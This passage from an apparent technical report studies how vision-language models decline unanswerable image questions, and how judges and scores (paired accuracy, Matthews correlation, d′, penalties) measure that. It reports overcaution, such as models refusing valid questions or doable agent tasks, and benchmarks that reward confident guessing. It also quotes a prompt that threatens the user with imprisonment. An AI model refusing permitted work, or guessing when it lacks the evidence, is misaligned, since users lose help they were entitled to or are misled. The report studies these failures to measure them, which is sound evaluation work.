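Madhusudhan and colleagues compared other prompts on MM-AQA, whose invalid items have damaged evidence or altered questions. Their standard prompt instructed the model to answer directly if it clearly could, but did not mention declining. The strongest abstention prompt added warnings that a wrong answer could have extreme consequences and that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, along with an instruction to say "I Don't Know" if unsure.

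The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both since replaced by newer models, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The table shows results for Claude and GPT-5 on the science questions from MMMU. The last column is derived for this report from the study's overall abstention rates.

| Model and method | Invalid questions declined | Valid questions answered correctly | Valid questions declined |
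|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 1.2% | 60.7% | 0% |
| with strong warning | 41.7% | 59.7% | 5% |
| with confidence rating, 3 or lower declined | 26.6% | 57.7% | 8% |
| with second model checking | 82.9% | 38.2% | 50% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 4.9% | 68.3% | 1% |
| with strong warning | 37.2% | 61.8% | 11% |
| with confidence rating, 3 or lower declined | 39.0% | 62.8% | 14% |
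| with second model checking | 61.7% | 53.6% | 22% |

The warning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by one percentage point and GPT-5's by 6.5 points, the latter above the study's general range of 1% to 5%. Claude declined about 14 more of the 300 valid questions than before but gave only about three fewer correct answers, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5 declined about 29 more and gave about 20 fewer correct answers.

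The warning had a larger effect on questions about long documents. With it, Claude declined 71.2% of the invalid questions, up from 17.0%, and GPT-5 declined 53.5%, up from 2.0%. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 and 1.7 points, respectively.

The warning combined threats, permission to decline and a set phrase for declining, so it is hard to say which part worked. The phrase matters because Madhusudhan and colleagues detected abstention by searching replies for expressions on a list. This method detects "I Don't Know" more easily than a model's own explanation of why a diagram is unreadable, so some of the increase may come from easier scoring. Testing a version with the permission and the phrase but no threats would help separate these effects.

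A plain instruction to abstain can be enough when the model can recognize the problem. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models on unusual and ambiguous images. Telling the models to abstain when uncertain made them almost perfectly robust in several settings with everyday photographs. It did not work for classifying the shapes of galaxies, because the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognize when they should be uncertain. MM-AQA's science questions also need specialist knowledge, which may be one reason the warning had less effect on them than on the document questions.

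Confidence ratings differed between the two parts in a similar way. The next table gives Claude's results under the standard prompt at different cut-offs. The figures for valid questions again come from the overall abstention rates.

| Ratings treated as declining | Science: invalid declined | Science: valid declined | Documents: invalid declined | Documents: valid declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
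| 1 | 5.5% | 0% | 26.1% | 2% |
| 1 or 2 | 14.2% | 3% | 42.5% | 3% |
| 1 to 3 | 26.5% | 8% | 52.7% | 6% |
| 1 to 4 | 58.9% | 34% | 76.6% | 19% |

With the strictest cut-off, which accepts only answers rated 5, Claude would decline invalid document questions at four times the rate of valid ones, but invalid science questions at less than twice the rate. The ratings are therefore useful for identifying invalid questions about documents, but much less so for scientific images. Madhusudhan and colleagues chose their main cut-off of 3 using the same questions they reported results on, which slightly inflates the scores. Choosing the cut-off on separate questions would avoid this.

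Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference by itself. Claude declined 1.6% of the invalid science questions with it and 1.2% without it. But when the prompt told Claude to list what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined 62.8% of the invalid questions and answered 64.3% of the valid ones correctly, slightly more than under the standard prompt. On documents, the same instruction led Claude to decline 82.8% of the invalid questions, but its accuracy on valid ones fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

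The second model, called the Verifier, received the question, the evidence and the first model's answer. Its instructions told it to look for flaws and that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". In the basic version it could only approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know", so it had to abstain when the first model answered a valid question wrongly. This partly explains why half of the valid science questions were declined, since Claude alone got 39% of them wrong. But assuming the first model answered as it did on its own, the Verifier rejected about 70% of the wrong answers and 37% of the correct ones.

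Letting the Verifier send answers back for up to three rounds of revision raised GPT-5's accuracy on valid science questions from 53.6% to 59.1%, but lowered the share of invalid questions it declined to answer from 61.7% to 45.8%. No combination of model, prompt and checking exceeded 65% on both measures in either part of the benchmark.

### A coding scheme for free replies

Many replies to open-ended questions are neither a clear answer nor a clear refusal. The following scheme classifies replies to the question "What colour is the horse?", asked about a photograph of a black cow.

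| Code | Example | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the premise | "There is no horse in the picture." | Yes |
| Says the evidence is lacking | "The picture is too dark to tell." | Yes, but the reason is wrong here |
| Hedges, then answers | "It's hard to be sure, but it looks brown." | No, unless the test accepts labelled guesses for that question |
| Corrects the premise and answers a nearby question | "There's no horse, but the cow is black." | Yes |
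| Refuses generically | "I can't help with that." | Yes, with no reason given |
| Answers | "Brown." | No |
| Unusable | An empty or garbled reply | Neither, so report it separately |

A coder should first decide whether the reply commits to an answer to the question as asked. A reply that does belongs under "answers" or "hedges, then answers", whatever else it contains, so "There is no horse. It is brown" is an answer. "It is black" is an answer too, even though the cow is black, because nothing in the reply indicates that the animal is not a horse. If the model reasons at length before replying, the coder should classify its final answer.

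The coder should also record whether the stated reason is correct. In one VAD-R photograph, a blue billboard is too distant and blurred for anyone to read its number. He and Chen tested a method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in which a classifier decides when to decline and the model completes a refusal that begins with a fixed phrase. With this method, the model replied that the question was unanswerable because there was no blue billboard. It also declined for the wrong reason when given the combined judge-then-answer prompt.

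Such cases are common enough to affect the results. The classifier method chose correctly between answering and declining for 81.3% of VAD-R's test questions, but only 26.0% of its replies gave a correct answer to a valid question or a correct explanation for an invalid one. The unaided model scored 30.0% on this second measure. Wrong answers to valid questions account for some of the gap between 81.3% and 26.0%.

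Generic refusals need their own category because some, such as refusals to read private text, are unrelated to missing evidence. A judge that checks only whether the model refused for lack of evidence, as in VAD-R, may count generic refusals as attempted answers.

### Phrase lists and model judges

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most testers classify them automatically. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I don't know", which works well when a model always declines in the same words. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to use fixed refusal sentences when an image was blank or did not belong to the question. For two of the trained versions, a search for those sentences agreed with a model judge on essentially all of 4,000 replies. For the original model, which declined in its own words, the two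 methods agreed on 78.8% of replies. The judge classified 26.9% of the original model's replies to blank images as declining, while the search found none.

A longer list of phrases catches more refusals but also mistakes more answers for refusals. In a separate test with 390 valid questions, 58 of the original model's replies contained wording from a general list of refusal phrases. A judge that also had information about the image classified only about seven of the 390 as abstentions. Phrase matching would have given a false abstention rate of 15% instead of 2%, presumably because many replies mentioned a limitation and then answered anyway.

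Ahmed and colleagues compared two model judges. The text-only judge, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, saw only the reply and looked for any sign of uncertainty about a missing or invalid image. It did not see even the question. The other judge, run on GPT-5.5, received the question, the reply, a statement of whether the image was blank or wrong, and a caption of the image that the tested model had actually seen. It answered up to four yes/no questions:

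1. Does the reply give a substantive answer?
2. Does it say that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it cannot answer from this image?
3. If the image is unrelated to the question, is the reply about what the image really shows?
4. Does the reply describe the subject of the question as if it were present?

For an invalid question, a reply counted as an unsupported answer if the fourth answer was "yes", regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the reply passed if the second or third answer was "yes".

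The five replies below show where the methods disagree. Ahmed and colleagues recorded the judges' and people's verdicts on the first three. The verdicts on the fourth (the billboard reply) and the fifth (an invented reply) follow from each method's rules. The phrase list contains "cannot", "can't", "don't know" and "unanswerable".

| Image and reply | Code | Phrase list | Text-only judge | Caption judge | People |
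|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image, question about a sign: "The image you provided is completely black, with no visible text" | Says the evidence is lacking | Answer | Answer | Abstention | Abstention |
| Wine label, question from another photograph: the sign "appears to be partially obscured", then an attempt to describe its text | Hedges, then answers | Answer | Answer | Answer | Describes the image shown |
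| Film poster, question about where a medical society met: ",metamodel" | Unusable | Answer | Answer | Answer | Unreadable |
| Unreadable billboard: "unanswerable, because there is no blue billboard sign" | Rejects the premise, wrongly | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention for the wrong reason |
| Black cow, question about a horse: "There's no horse, but the cow is black." | Corrects the premise | Answer | Probably an answer | Abstention | Abstention |

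In the first row, the text-only judge could not check that the image was black, so it mistook an accurate report for a description of a picture. The second row partly reflects a dispute about definitions. The human judges accepted the reply because it described the photograph the model was given, but the coding scheme counts it as a hedged answer because it never mentions that the photograph does not fit the question. All three automatic methods correctly classify the billboard reply as an abstention but miss that its reason is false. The fifth reply is probably the most helpful, yet a phrase list would mark it as a failure.

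### Checking the judges against people

To check their judges, Ahmed and colleagues had two people label 420 replies without knowing which version of the model had produced them or what the judges had decided. A third person settled the 99 cases where the two disagreed. The sample deliberately included many replies on which the judges disagreed, so they weighted the results to match the full set. They also tried the caption judge with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5.5.

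In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "unsupported answer" labels that people agreed with. Recall is the share of people's "unsupported answer" labels that the judge also gave.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Precision | Recall | Share of replies called unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 48% | 96% | 49% |
| With caption, GPT-5.5 | 0.63 | 60% | 96% | 39% |
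| With caption, GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 78% | 92% | 29% |
| People | | | | 25% |

All three judges overestimated the problem, the text-only judge by a factor of two. The first and last judges use the same model, so the improvement from 0.47 to 0.79 must come from the extra information and the more specific questions. GPT-5.5 being a stronger model therefore does not fully explain the caption judge's lead over the text-only judge.

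GPT-4o mini's apparent advantage over GPT-5.5 depends on how the study treated garbled replies. People labelled these "unreadable", which did not count as unsupported. When the researchers counted them as unsupported, kappa rose to 0.84 for GPT-5.5 and fell to 0.63 for GPT-4o mini. This is a good reason to give unusable replies their own code before choosing a judge.

The captions were at most a dozen words long, and another model had written most of them. This mattered little for blank and wrong images, since GPT-5.5 classified 97.9% of 12,000 replies the same way when the researchers gave it the images themselves. People also had trouble with the harder cases. The two labellers disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same general type as the right one, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank images.

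If a judge's precision and recall are known, a tester can correct its overall rate:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

For the caption judge with GPT-5.5, this gives 0.390 × 0.604 ÷ 0.957, or 24.6%. The result necessarily matches the human figure because the precision and recall come from the same labels, but the formula can also estimate the rate in a larger set of similar replies.

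Applying one correction to every model is risky because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. The caption judge found unsupported answers in 44.8% of the original model's replies and 51.4% of those from one retrained version. Human labels gave estimates of 39.4% and 22.4%, which reverses the order, although the margins of error for these two estimates just overlap. Ahmed and colleagues say in their main text that the human labels preserved the ranking of the five versions they checked, but these detailed figures contradict that.

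Their check also covered only blank and wrong images. It included no valid questions, so it did not measure how accurately the judge detects false abstention. It also left out cases where the photograph is the right one but a detail is obscured, and a short caption would help the judge much less in those cases. A judge cannot tell from "A street with a blue billboard" whether the number on the billboard is readable. He and Chen handle this better when they score content, because they give their judge a written explanation of what evidence is missing. A tester who follows their example should still label a sample of replies from each model by hand, covering valid questions and every kind of invalid one.

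## Scoring that separates understanding from always answering or always declining

After classifying every reply, a tester has to turn the counts into a score, and the choice of score can determine which system ranks highest. For example, four hypothetical systems might each take a test of 100 valid and 100 invalid questions, arranged as 100 pairs of twins. System A always answers, and B always declines. C reads images as well as A but declines half of all questions at random. D declines mostly when the question is invalid.

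| System | Valid: correct | Valid: wrong | Valid: declined | Invalid: declined | Invalid: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always answers) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B (always declines) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C (declines at random) | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D (discriminates) | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 30 |

Only D's refusals depend on whether a question is valid, so a good score should put D clearly ahead of the other three.

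### Plain accuracy and the mix of questions

Plain accuracy is the number of valid questions answered correctly plus the number of invalid ones declined, divided by the total. A scores 40% (80 out of 200), C 45%, B 50% and D 70%. D comes first, but B scores higher than A even though it never looks at the pictures.

The ranking also depends on the share of invalid questions. If the systems behave as before on a test in which 90% of the questions are valid, A scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 72% and D scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 70% = 70%. A scores higher than D whenever more than 87.5% of the questions are valid. In VizWiz, where 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable by one count, D would lead by 70% to 57%.

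The same problem affects other tests with two kinds of case. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that rates damage to buildings, points out that if a test contains many "Red" cases, a model can gain accuracy by giving that rating more often, without getting better at telling those buildings from the rest.

A tester can remove the effect of the mix of valid and invalid questions by giving equal weight to the success rate on each type. But B still scores 50%, so the tester also needs a second score that gives no credit for giving the same reply to every question.

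### The harmonic mean and paired scores

One option is the harmonic mean of the two rates. If *V* is the share of valid questions answered correctly and *I* is the share of invalid questions declined:

harmonic mean = 2 × *V* × *I* ÷ (*V* + *I*)

A and B both score 0 because each has one rate of 0. C scores 0.44 and D scores 0.70. As with the harmonic mean-per-type accuracy in TDIUC, a low value sharply lowers the result.

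In *Dr. No*'s tests on UNK-VQA, the open model LLaVA-1.6 answered 37.5% of the valid questions correctly and declined 33.2% of the invalid ones. When instructed to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, it refused almost everything, and the figures became 6.1% and 93.8%. The ordinary average of the two figures rose from 35.4% to 50.0%, which looks like a large improvement, but the harmonic mean fell from 35.2% to 11.5%.

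One weakness of the harmonic mean is that random behaviour can score well above 0. C gets 0.44 with no ability to recognize an invalid question, and a system with A's visual ability could reach 0.45 by declining about 47% of questions at random. A score of 0.45 could therefore come from a system with a modest ability to tell valid questions from invalid ones, or from one with no such ability.

Paired scoring is stricter. Dual accuracy, which Miyai and colleagues used for MM-UPD, gives credit for a pair only if the system answers the valid twin correctly and declines the invalid one. A and B get 0%, since each fails one twin in every pair. A system that declines at random with probability *q* makes the right decision on both twins with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 25%. C's expected score is lower still, at 20%, because it also gets a fifth of its answers to valid questions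 wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 25% ceiling in a test of whether software agents recognize when they should not carry out a task.

D's dual accuracy cannot be worked out from the two rates alone. D fails on 30 valid questions and 30 invalid ones:

- If the failures fall in the same 30 pairs, D gets the other 70 pairs right and scores 70%.
- If they fall in 60 different pairs, D gets only 40 pairs right and scores 40%.
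- If failing on one twin has no connection with failing on the other, D should score about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

D treats both twins alike, either answering both or declining both, in 40 pairs when it scores 40% but in only 20 when it scores 70%. The paired score therefore reflects a difference in behaviour that the rates leave out, and a tester has to count the pairs to get it.

Liu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 76.1% of the tasks an agent should carry out and 79.0% of the tasks it should decline. Given those rates, the share of pairs in which it handled both versions correctly could be anywhere from 55.1% to 76.1%. It was 59.1%, close to the 60.1% expected if failures on the two versions were unrelated.

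### The Matthews correlation

The measures so far combine two abilities, recognizing that a question is valid and getting the answer right. The Matthews correlation, in its usual form, measures only the decision to answer or decline:

MCC = (invalid declined × valid answered − invalid answered × valid declined) ÷ √(all declined × all answered × all invalid × all valid)

For D this is (70 × 90 − 30 × 10) ÷ √(80 × 120 × 100 × 100), or 0.61. C scores exactly 0. For A and B the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which testers usually record as 0. A system that decides correctly on every question scores 1.

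Because "valid answered" includes wrong answers, D would still score 0.61 if all 90 of its answers to valid questions were wrong. The score also depends on the mix of questions. If D kept the same rates on a test with 90% valid questions, its score would fall to 0.49.

Madhusudhan and colleagues used a different version for MM-AQA, the benchmark with an estimated human score of 0.83. It counts only correct answers as successes on valid questions. It treats a wrong answer to a valid question and any answer to an invalid one as the same kind of error. Under this formula, D scores 0.46 and C scores −0.10.

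A random system therefore does not score 0 on this version, although the paper's table lists random abstention as exactly 0. If that baseline declined half of the valid science questions, the formula gives it about −0.23 on science. A score slightly above 0 on MM-AQA is better evidence than it seems that a system can tell valid questions from unanswerable ones, and these scores are not comparable with ordinary Matthews correlations.

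### Separating discrimination from bias

Two systems can differ in how well they tell invalid questions from valid ones, or merely in how readily they decline. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human judgements, gives a number for each. Let *H* be the rate of declining invalid questions and *F* the rate of declining valid ones. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2

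Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.7) is 0.52 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28.

The theory behind the formulas is that each question gives the system some evidence that the question is invalid. Valid questions usually give less of this evidence than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap. The system declines whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The discrimination measure *d′* is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations. The bias measure *c* is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a positive value means the system is biased towards answering.

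D has *H* = 0.7 and *F* = 0.1, which gives *d′* ≈ 1.81 and *c* ≈ 0.38. It discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards answering. With the same *d′* and a neutral threshold, it would decline about 82% of invalid questions and 18% of valid ones. C has *d′* = 0 and *c* = 0.

The formulas don't work for A and B because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. The usual fix is to replace each rate with (*x* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1), where *x* is the number of questions declined and *n* is the total number of questions. Both systems then have *d′* = 0, with *c* ≈ 2.58 for A and −2.58 for B. A tester who uses this correction for one system should use it for all of them. It lowers D's *d′* slightly, to 1.78.

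*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same measures to test whether models can recognize an individual animal, and it gives a scale for reading *d′*. With a neutral threshold, a *d′* of 0.5 counts as weak and corresponds to 60% balanced accuracy, 1 corresponds to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

The two measures help explain some of the earlier results. When He and Chen asked models to judge whether each VAD-R question was answerable, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more of the invalid questions than GPT-5.4 mini did, but also far more of the valid ones. Its rates give *d′* ≈ 1.93 and *c* ≈ −1.26, while those of GPT-5.4 mini give 2.54 and 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 was therefore worse at telling valid questions from invalid ones, and was strongly biased towards refusing.

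The second model that checked answers in Madhusudhan and colleagues' study also looks less impressive when measured by *d′*. On science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the checker and the standard prompt declined about twice as many invalid questions as it did with the strong warning and no checker. But *d′* was only 0.95 with the checker, against about 1.5 with the warning, because the checker also rejected many more answers to valid questions. With GPT-5, *d′* was higher with the checker (about 1.1) than with the warning (about 0.9).

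### What the signal detection model assumes

The formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in both groups and that the system applies one threshold to all questions. A single pair of *H* and *F* cannot test these assumptions, because two rates will always fit a model with two unknowns. A tester also needs confidence ratings or several prompts that change how readily the system declines. If the model fits, *d′* should stay roughly constant as *c* moves.

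*Represented but misread* (2026) tried this approach with language models that judged texts. In 14 comparisons designed to change only the bias, *c* shifted reliably every time. *d′* shifted in three, and its average shift across all 14 was 0.10. These results support the approach well, at least for text.

Instructions to decline can do more than move the threshold, though. Liu and colleagues told three agents to check each task for problems before acting, and to refuse or ask for clarification if they found any:

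| Agent | *d′* before | *d′* after | *c* before | *c* after | Paired score before | Paired score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 40.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 1.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 0.01 | −0.65 | 59.1% | 51.2% |

The first two models had leaned heavily towards acting, and the instruction improved both their threshold and their discrimination. Opus started with a nearly neutral threshold, so the same instruction mostly made it refuse tasks it could have done. Judged only by the rate of correct refusals, all three would have seemed to improve.

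Bias is harder to compare between systems than discrimination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, ranked models using signal detection and a second statistical method. The rank agreement between the two methods was 0.99 for discrimination but 0.77 for bias, rising to 0.99 when *c* was divided by *d′*. A threshold 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint is a proportionally larger shift for a system whose two groups are half a standard deviation apart than for one whose groups are three apart.

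The most doubtful assumption in a VQA test is probably that invalid questions form one group. A question about a horse that isn't in the image may give a system strong evidence that something is wrong, while a question about a blurred number gives hardly any. Calculating *d′* separately for each kind of invalid question helps if each kind has enough items. If the system supplies a confidence score, the tester can also report AUROC, which does not assume bell curves or depend on a particular threshold.

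### Why scoring without penalties rewards guessing

None of these measures accounts for how bad a wrong answer is. Many ordinary benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. If a model estimates that "brown" has a 5% chance of being right, answering "brown" would score 0.05 points on average by that estimate and declining would score zero, so the best strategy is always to guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

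Invalid questions weaken the incentive to guess but do not remove it. Under plain accuracy, declining earns a point if the question is invalid, so a model scores best by declining whenever the question is more likely to be invalid than the model's answer is to be right. A model that is sure a question is valid should still guess, however little it knows about the answer. Guessing is the better choice more often when the test contains fewer invalid questions, which is why A could overtake D.

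Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and setting the penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.)

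*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without images. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining earns none, it scores −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A program that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than both.

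The prompt also affects scores. When the researchers told the models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its earlier score was lower partly because it declined more often, not because it had less knowledge.

Stating the penalty in the prompt makes the test fairer, because a model can then adjust its caution to match. But it also changes what the test measures, because it signals that declining may be appropriate, as any instruction to abstain does. Ordinary users seldom say how serious a mistake would be. A tester interested in unprompted behaviour can leave the penalty out of the prompt and still apply it when scoring.

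### Effective reliability

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) introduced effective reliability, the best-known VQA score with a penalty. An answer that is at least partly correct earns its VQA accuracy, which is above 0 and at most 1. A completely wrong answer receives a penalty, here called *L*, and declining earns 0. The score is the average over all questions.

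A tester can apply this to a test with invalid questions by counting any answer to an invalid question as completely wrong. With a penalty of 1, system A scores (80 − 20 − 100) ÷ 200 = −0.20. The table shows the scores for the other systems and penalties.

| System | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.60 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −2.80 |
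| D | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −2.15 |

A perfect system would score only 0.50 on this test, because correctly declining an invalid question avoids the penalty but earns no points.

Whitehead and colleagues tested four models on the balanced VQA dataset of Goyal and colleagues, with penalties of 1, 10 and 100. They let each model decline by withholding its answer when its confidence fell below a cut-off, which they chose for each penalty using separate questions. The next table gives the results, multiplied by 100, for CLIP-ViL, their most accurate model.

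| How CLIP-ViL decided whether to answer | *L* = 1 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2162.8 |
| Used the probability it gave its answer | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Used a trained selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Declined exactly when wrong | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The selector was a small neural network that predicted how accurate an answer would be from the model's representations of the image, the question and the answer. It helped most when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. At a penalty of 100, the model with the selector answered 11.4% of the questions, down from 79.1% at a penalty of 1.

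With such a high penalty, a few wrong labels could distort the result, so Whitehead and colleagues manually checked the answers that had lost points at that penalty. Most were wrong, and removing the unfair penalties changed the scores slightly but not the rankings.

### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve avoids choosing one penalty in advance. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. On the invented test, the systems have these values:

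| System | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% |
| B | 0% | Undefined |
| C | 50% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 41.7% |

C answers half as many questions as A but is wrong just as often when it answers, because random refusals remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. D lowers the risk by declining the questions it should.

To draw the curve, a tester ranks the replies by the system's confidence and calculates the risk at each cut-off. A lower curve is better, and the area beneath it summarizes the whole range. Another common summary is the highest coverage a system can reach without exceeding a given risk. If no more than 1% of its answers could be wrong, CLIP-ViL could answer 6.8% of the questions using its own probabilities and 15.7% using the selector. A system that declined only its errors could have answered 65.7%. At a risk of 20%, the two methods gave nearly the same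 coverage, 82.3% and 82.7%.

A loose risk limit can also make a system that ignores the picture look good. Whitehead and colleagues trained a selector that saw only the question. On a validation set, its coverage was 76.3% at 20% risk, compared with 82.3% for a selector with all the information. At 1% risk, its coverage was 0.02%, compared with 12.9%. Some types of question are easier than others, so the wording alone can help a selector avoid a fair number of errors, but it cannot identify answers that are almost certainly right.

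A good risk-coverage curve also doesn't prove that a system recognizes invalid questions, because declining an invalid question improves the curve as much as declining a valid one that the system would get wrong. On the valid questions alone, 22.2% of D's answers are wrong, slightly more than A's 20%. D's refusals there removed no more errors than random refusals would have, so its lower overall risk comes entirely from the invalid questions. Another system could have the same overall risk because it declines valid questions it would get wrong, even if it doesn't recognize invalid ones.

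### Who decides the penalty

The strongest objection to scores with penalties is that the penalty is a value judgement. In the invented test, A has the highest score when *L* is below about 0.14, D when it is between 0.14 and 1.4, and B when it is higher. The threshold formula explains the upper limit of D's range. D is right in 70 of its 120 answers, or 58.3%, so someone who wants answers only when they are at least 60% likely to be right would do better with no answers at all, unless D could become more selective.

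The range of penalties for which D leads also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% are valid, D leads only when the penalty is between about 1.3 and 3. Below that, A's extra correct answers outweigh its extra mistakes. A test with equal numbers of valid and invalid questions can therefore accurately measure how well systems tell the two apart and still be a poor basis for choosing a system for a product.

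Whitehead and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on where people use the system, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe the value of a response as "context specific and subjective". Misidentifying a sport in an old photograph may do no harm, but misidentifying a pill can be dangerous. Giving 0 for every refusal is also a judgement, because a blind person who cannot get an expiry date read out has lost something, even if the application has avoided a mistake.

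However, a score without an explicit penalty still reflects a value judgment. Plain accuracy counts a wrong answer to a valid question the same as a refusal, which few people asking about medicines would accept. The harmonic mean also sets a trade-off between the two rates that no user chose. It is best to publish the counts, so that readers can apply their own penalty, and to state the range of penalties over which each system leads. If one system leads across the whole plausible range, readers can choose it without agreeing on the penalty.

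### A minimum report

A tester should first report the two rates, with the results for valid questions split into correct, wrong and declined. The tester should then give a paired score, if the test has twins, and the same figures for systems that always answer, always decline or decline at random. These should appear alongside a text-only baseline, because a system can gain credit by using cues in the wording even on a measure that gives none for constant replies.

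For example, suppose the invalid twins are rewritten questions with slightly odd phrasing. A fifth system, E, never receives the images. It declines 90 of the 100 invalid questions because of their phrasing, declines 10 of the valid ones and correctly guesses the answers to 30 of the rest. Its *d′* is 2.56 and its Matthews correlation is 0.80, both well above D's. E's failure to use the images shows up in its low accuracy on valid questions and in its paired score. The table gives an example of a short report on D, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The paired scores assume that success on one twin is unrelated to success on the other.

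| System | Valid: correct | Valid: declined | Invalid: declined | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% (60–78) | 10% (6–17) | 70% (60–78) | 49% (39–59) |
| Always answers | 80% (71–87) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) |
| Always declines | 0% (0–4) | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | 0% (0–4) |
| Declines at random | 40% (31–50) | 50% (40–60) | 50% (40–60) | 20% (13–29) |
| Text-only | 30% (22–40) | 10% (6–17) | 90% (83–94) | 27% (19–36) |

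If E were a real baseline, D's 70% on invalid questions would be poor evidence that it had used the images. The tester would need to fix the wording before drawing any conclusion from that figure.

The report should also break down the results by kind of invalid question. With the strong warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 47.6% of MM-AQA's invalid science questions overall, but the rate ranged from 26.2% when part of the image was missing to 78.5% when the wording made the question unanswerable. The same model's overall rate would have been much higher on a benchmark with more questions of the second kind.

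Rates measured on small groups of questions are imprecise. If a system declines 14 of 20 questions about hidden objects, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The common formula for the standard error of a rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), fails when the measured rate is at or near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of 0 for a system that declines none of 100 questions, although the true rate could be nearly 4%. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson method, which handles such cases better.

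A bootstrap is usually the easiest way to get a 95% interval for paired scores, *d′* and differences between systems. The tester draws pairs at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The tester draws whole pairs because twins share an image or a question, so their results are not independent. If several pairs use the same photograph, the tester should draw photographs instead and keep each one's questions together. Even with 100 questions of each type, D's *d′* of 1.81 has an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.2, so another system with a *d′* of 1.6 might be just as good.

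## How models respond when the image is there but does not support the question

A model that recognizes nearly every object in a photograph may still describe one that isn't there if the question assumes it is. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the absent object looks like something in the picture. They called the failure premise-induced visual fixation hallucination (PVFH).

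For each of 258 COCO photographs, the model Qwen3.5-Plus picked a clearly visible object and named a similar-looking object that was not in the picture. One photograph, for example, shows a newspaper but no magazine. Wang and colleagues then asked four questions about each photograph.

| Question | Right reply | What an error suggests | Published average | Ten models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
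| Is the newspaper in the image? | "Yes" | The model can't recognize the object | 97.36% | 97.2% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | "No" | It mistakes the newspaper for a magazine | 77.78% | 76.0% |
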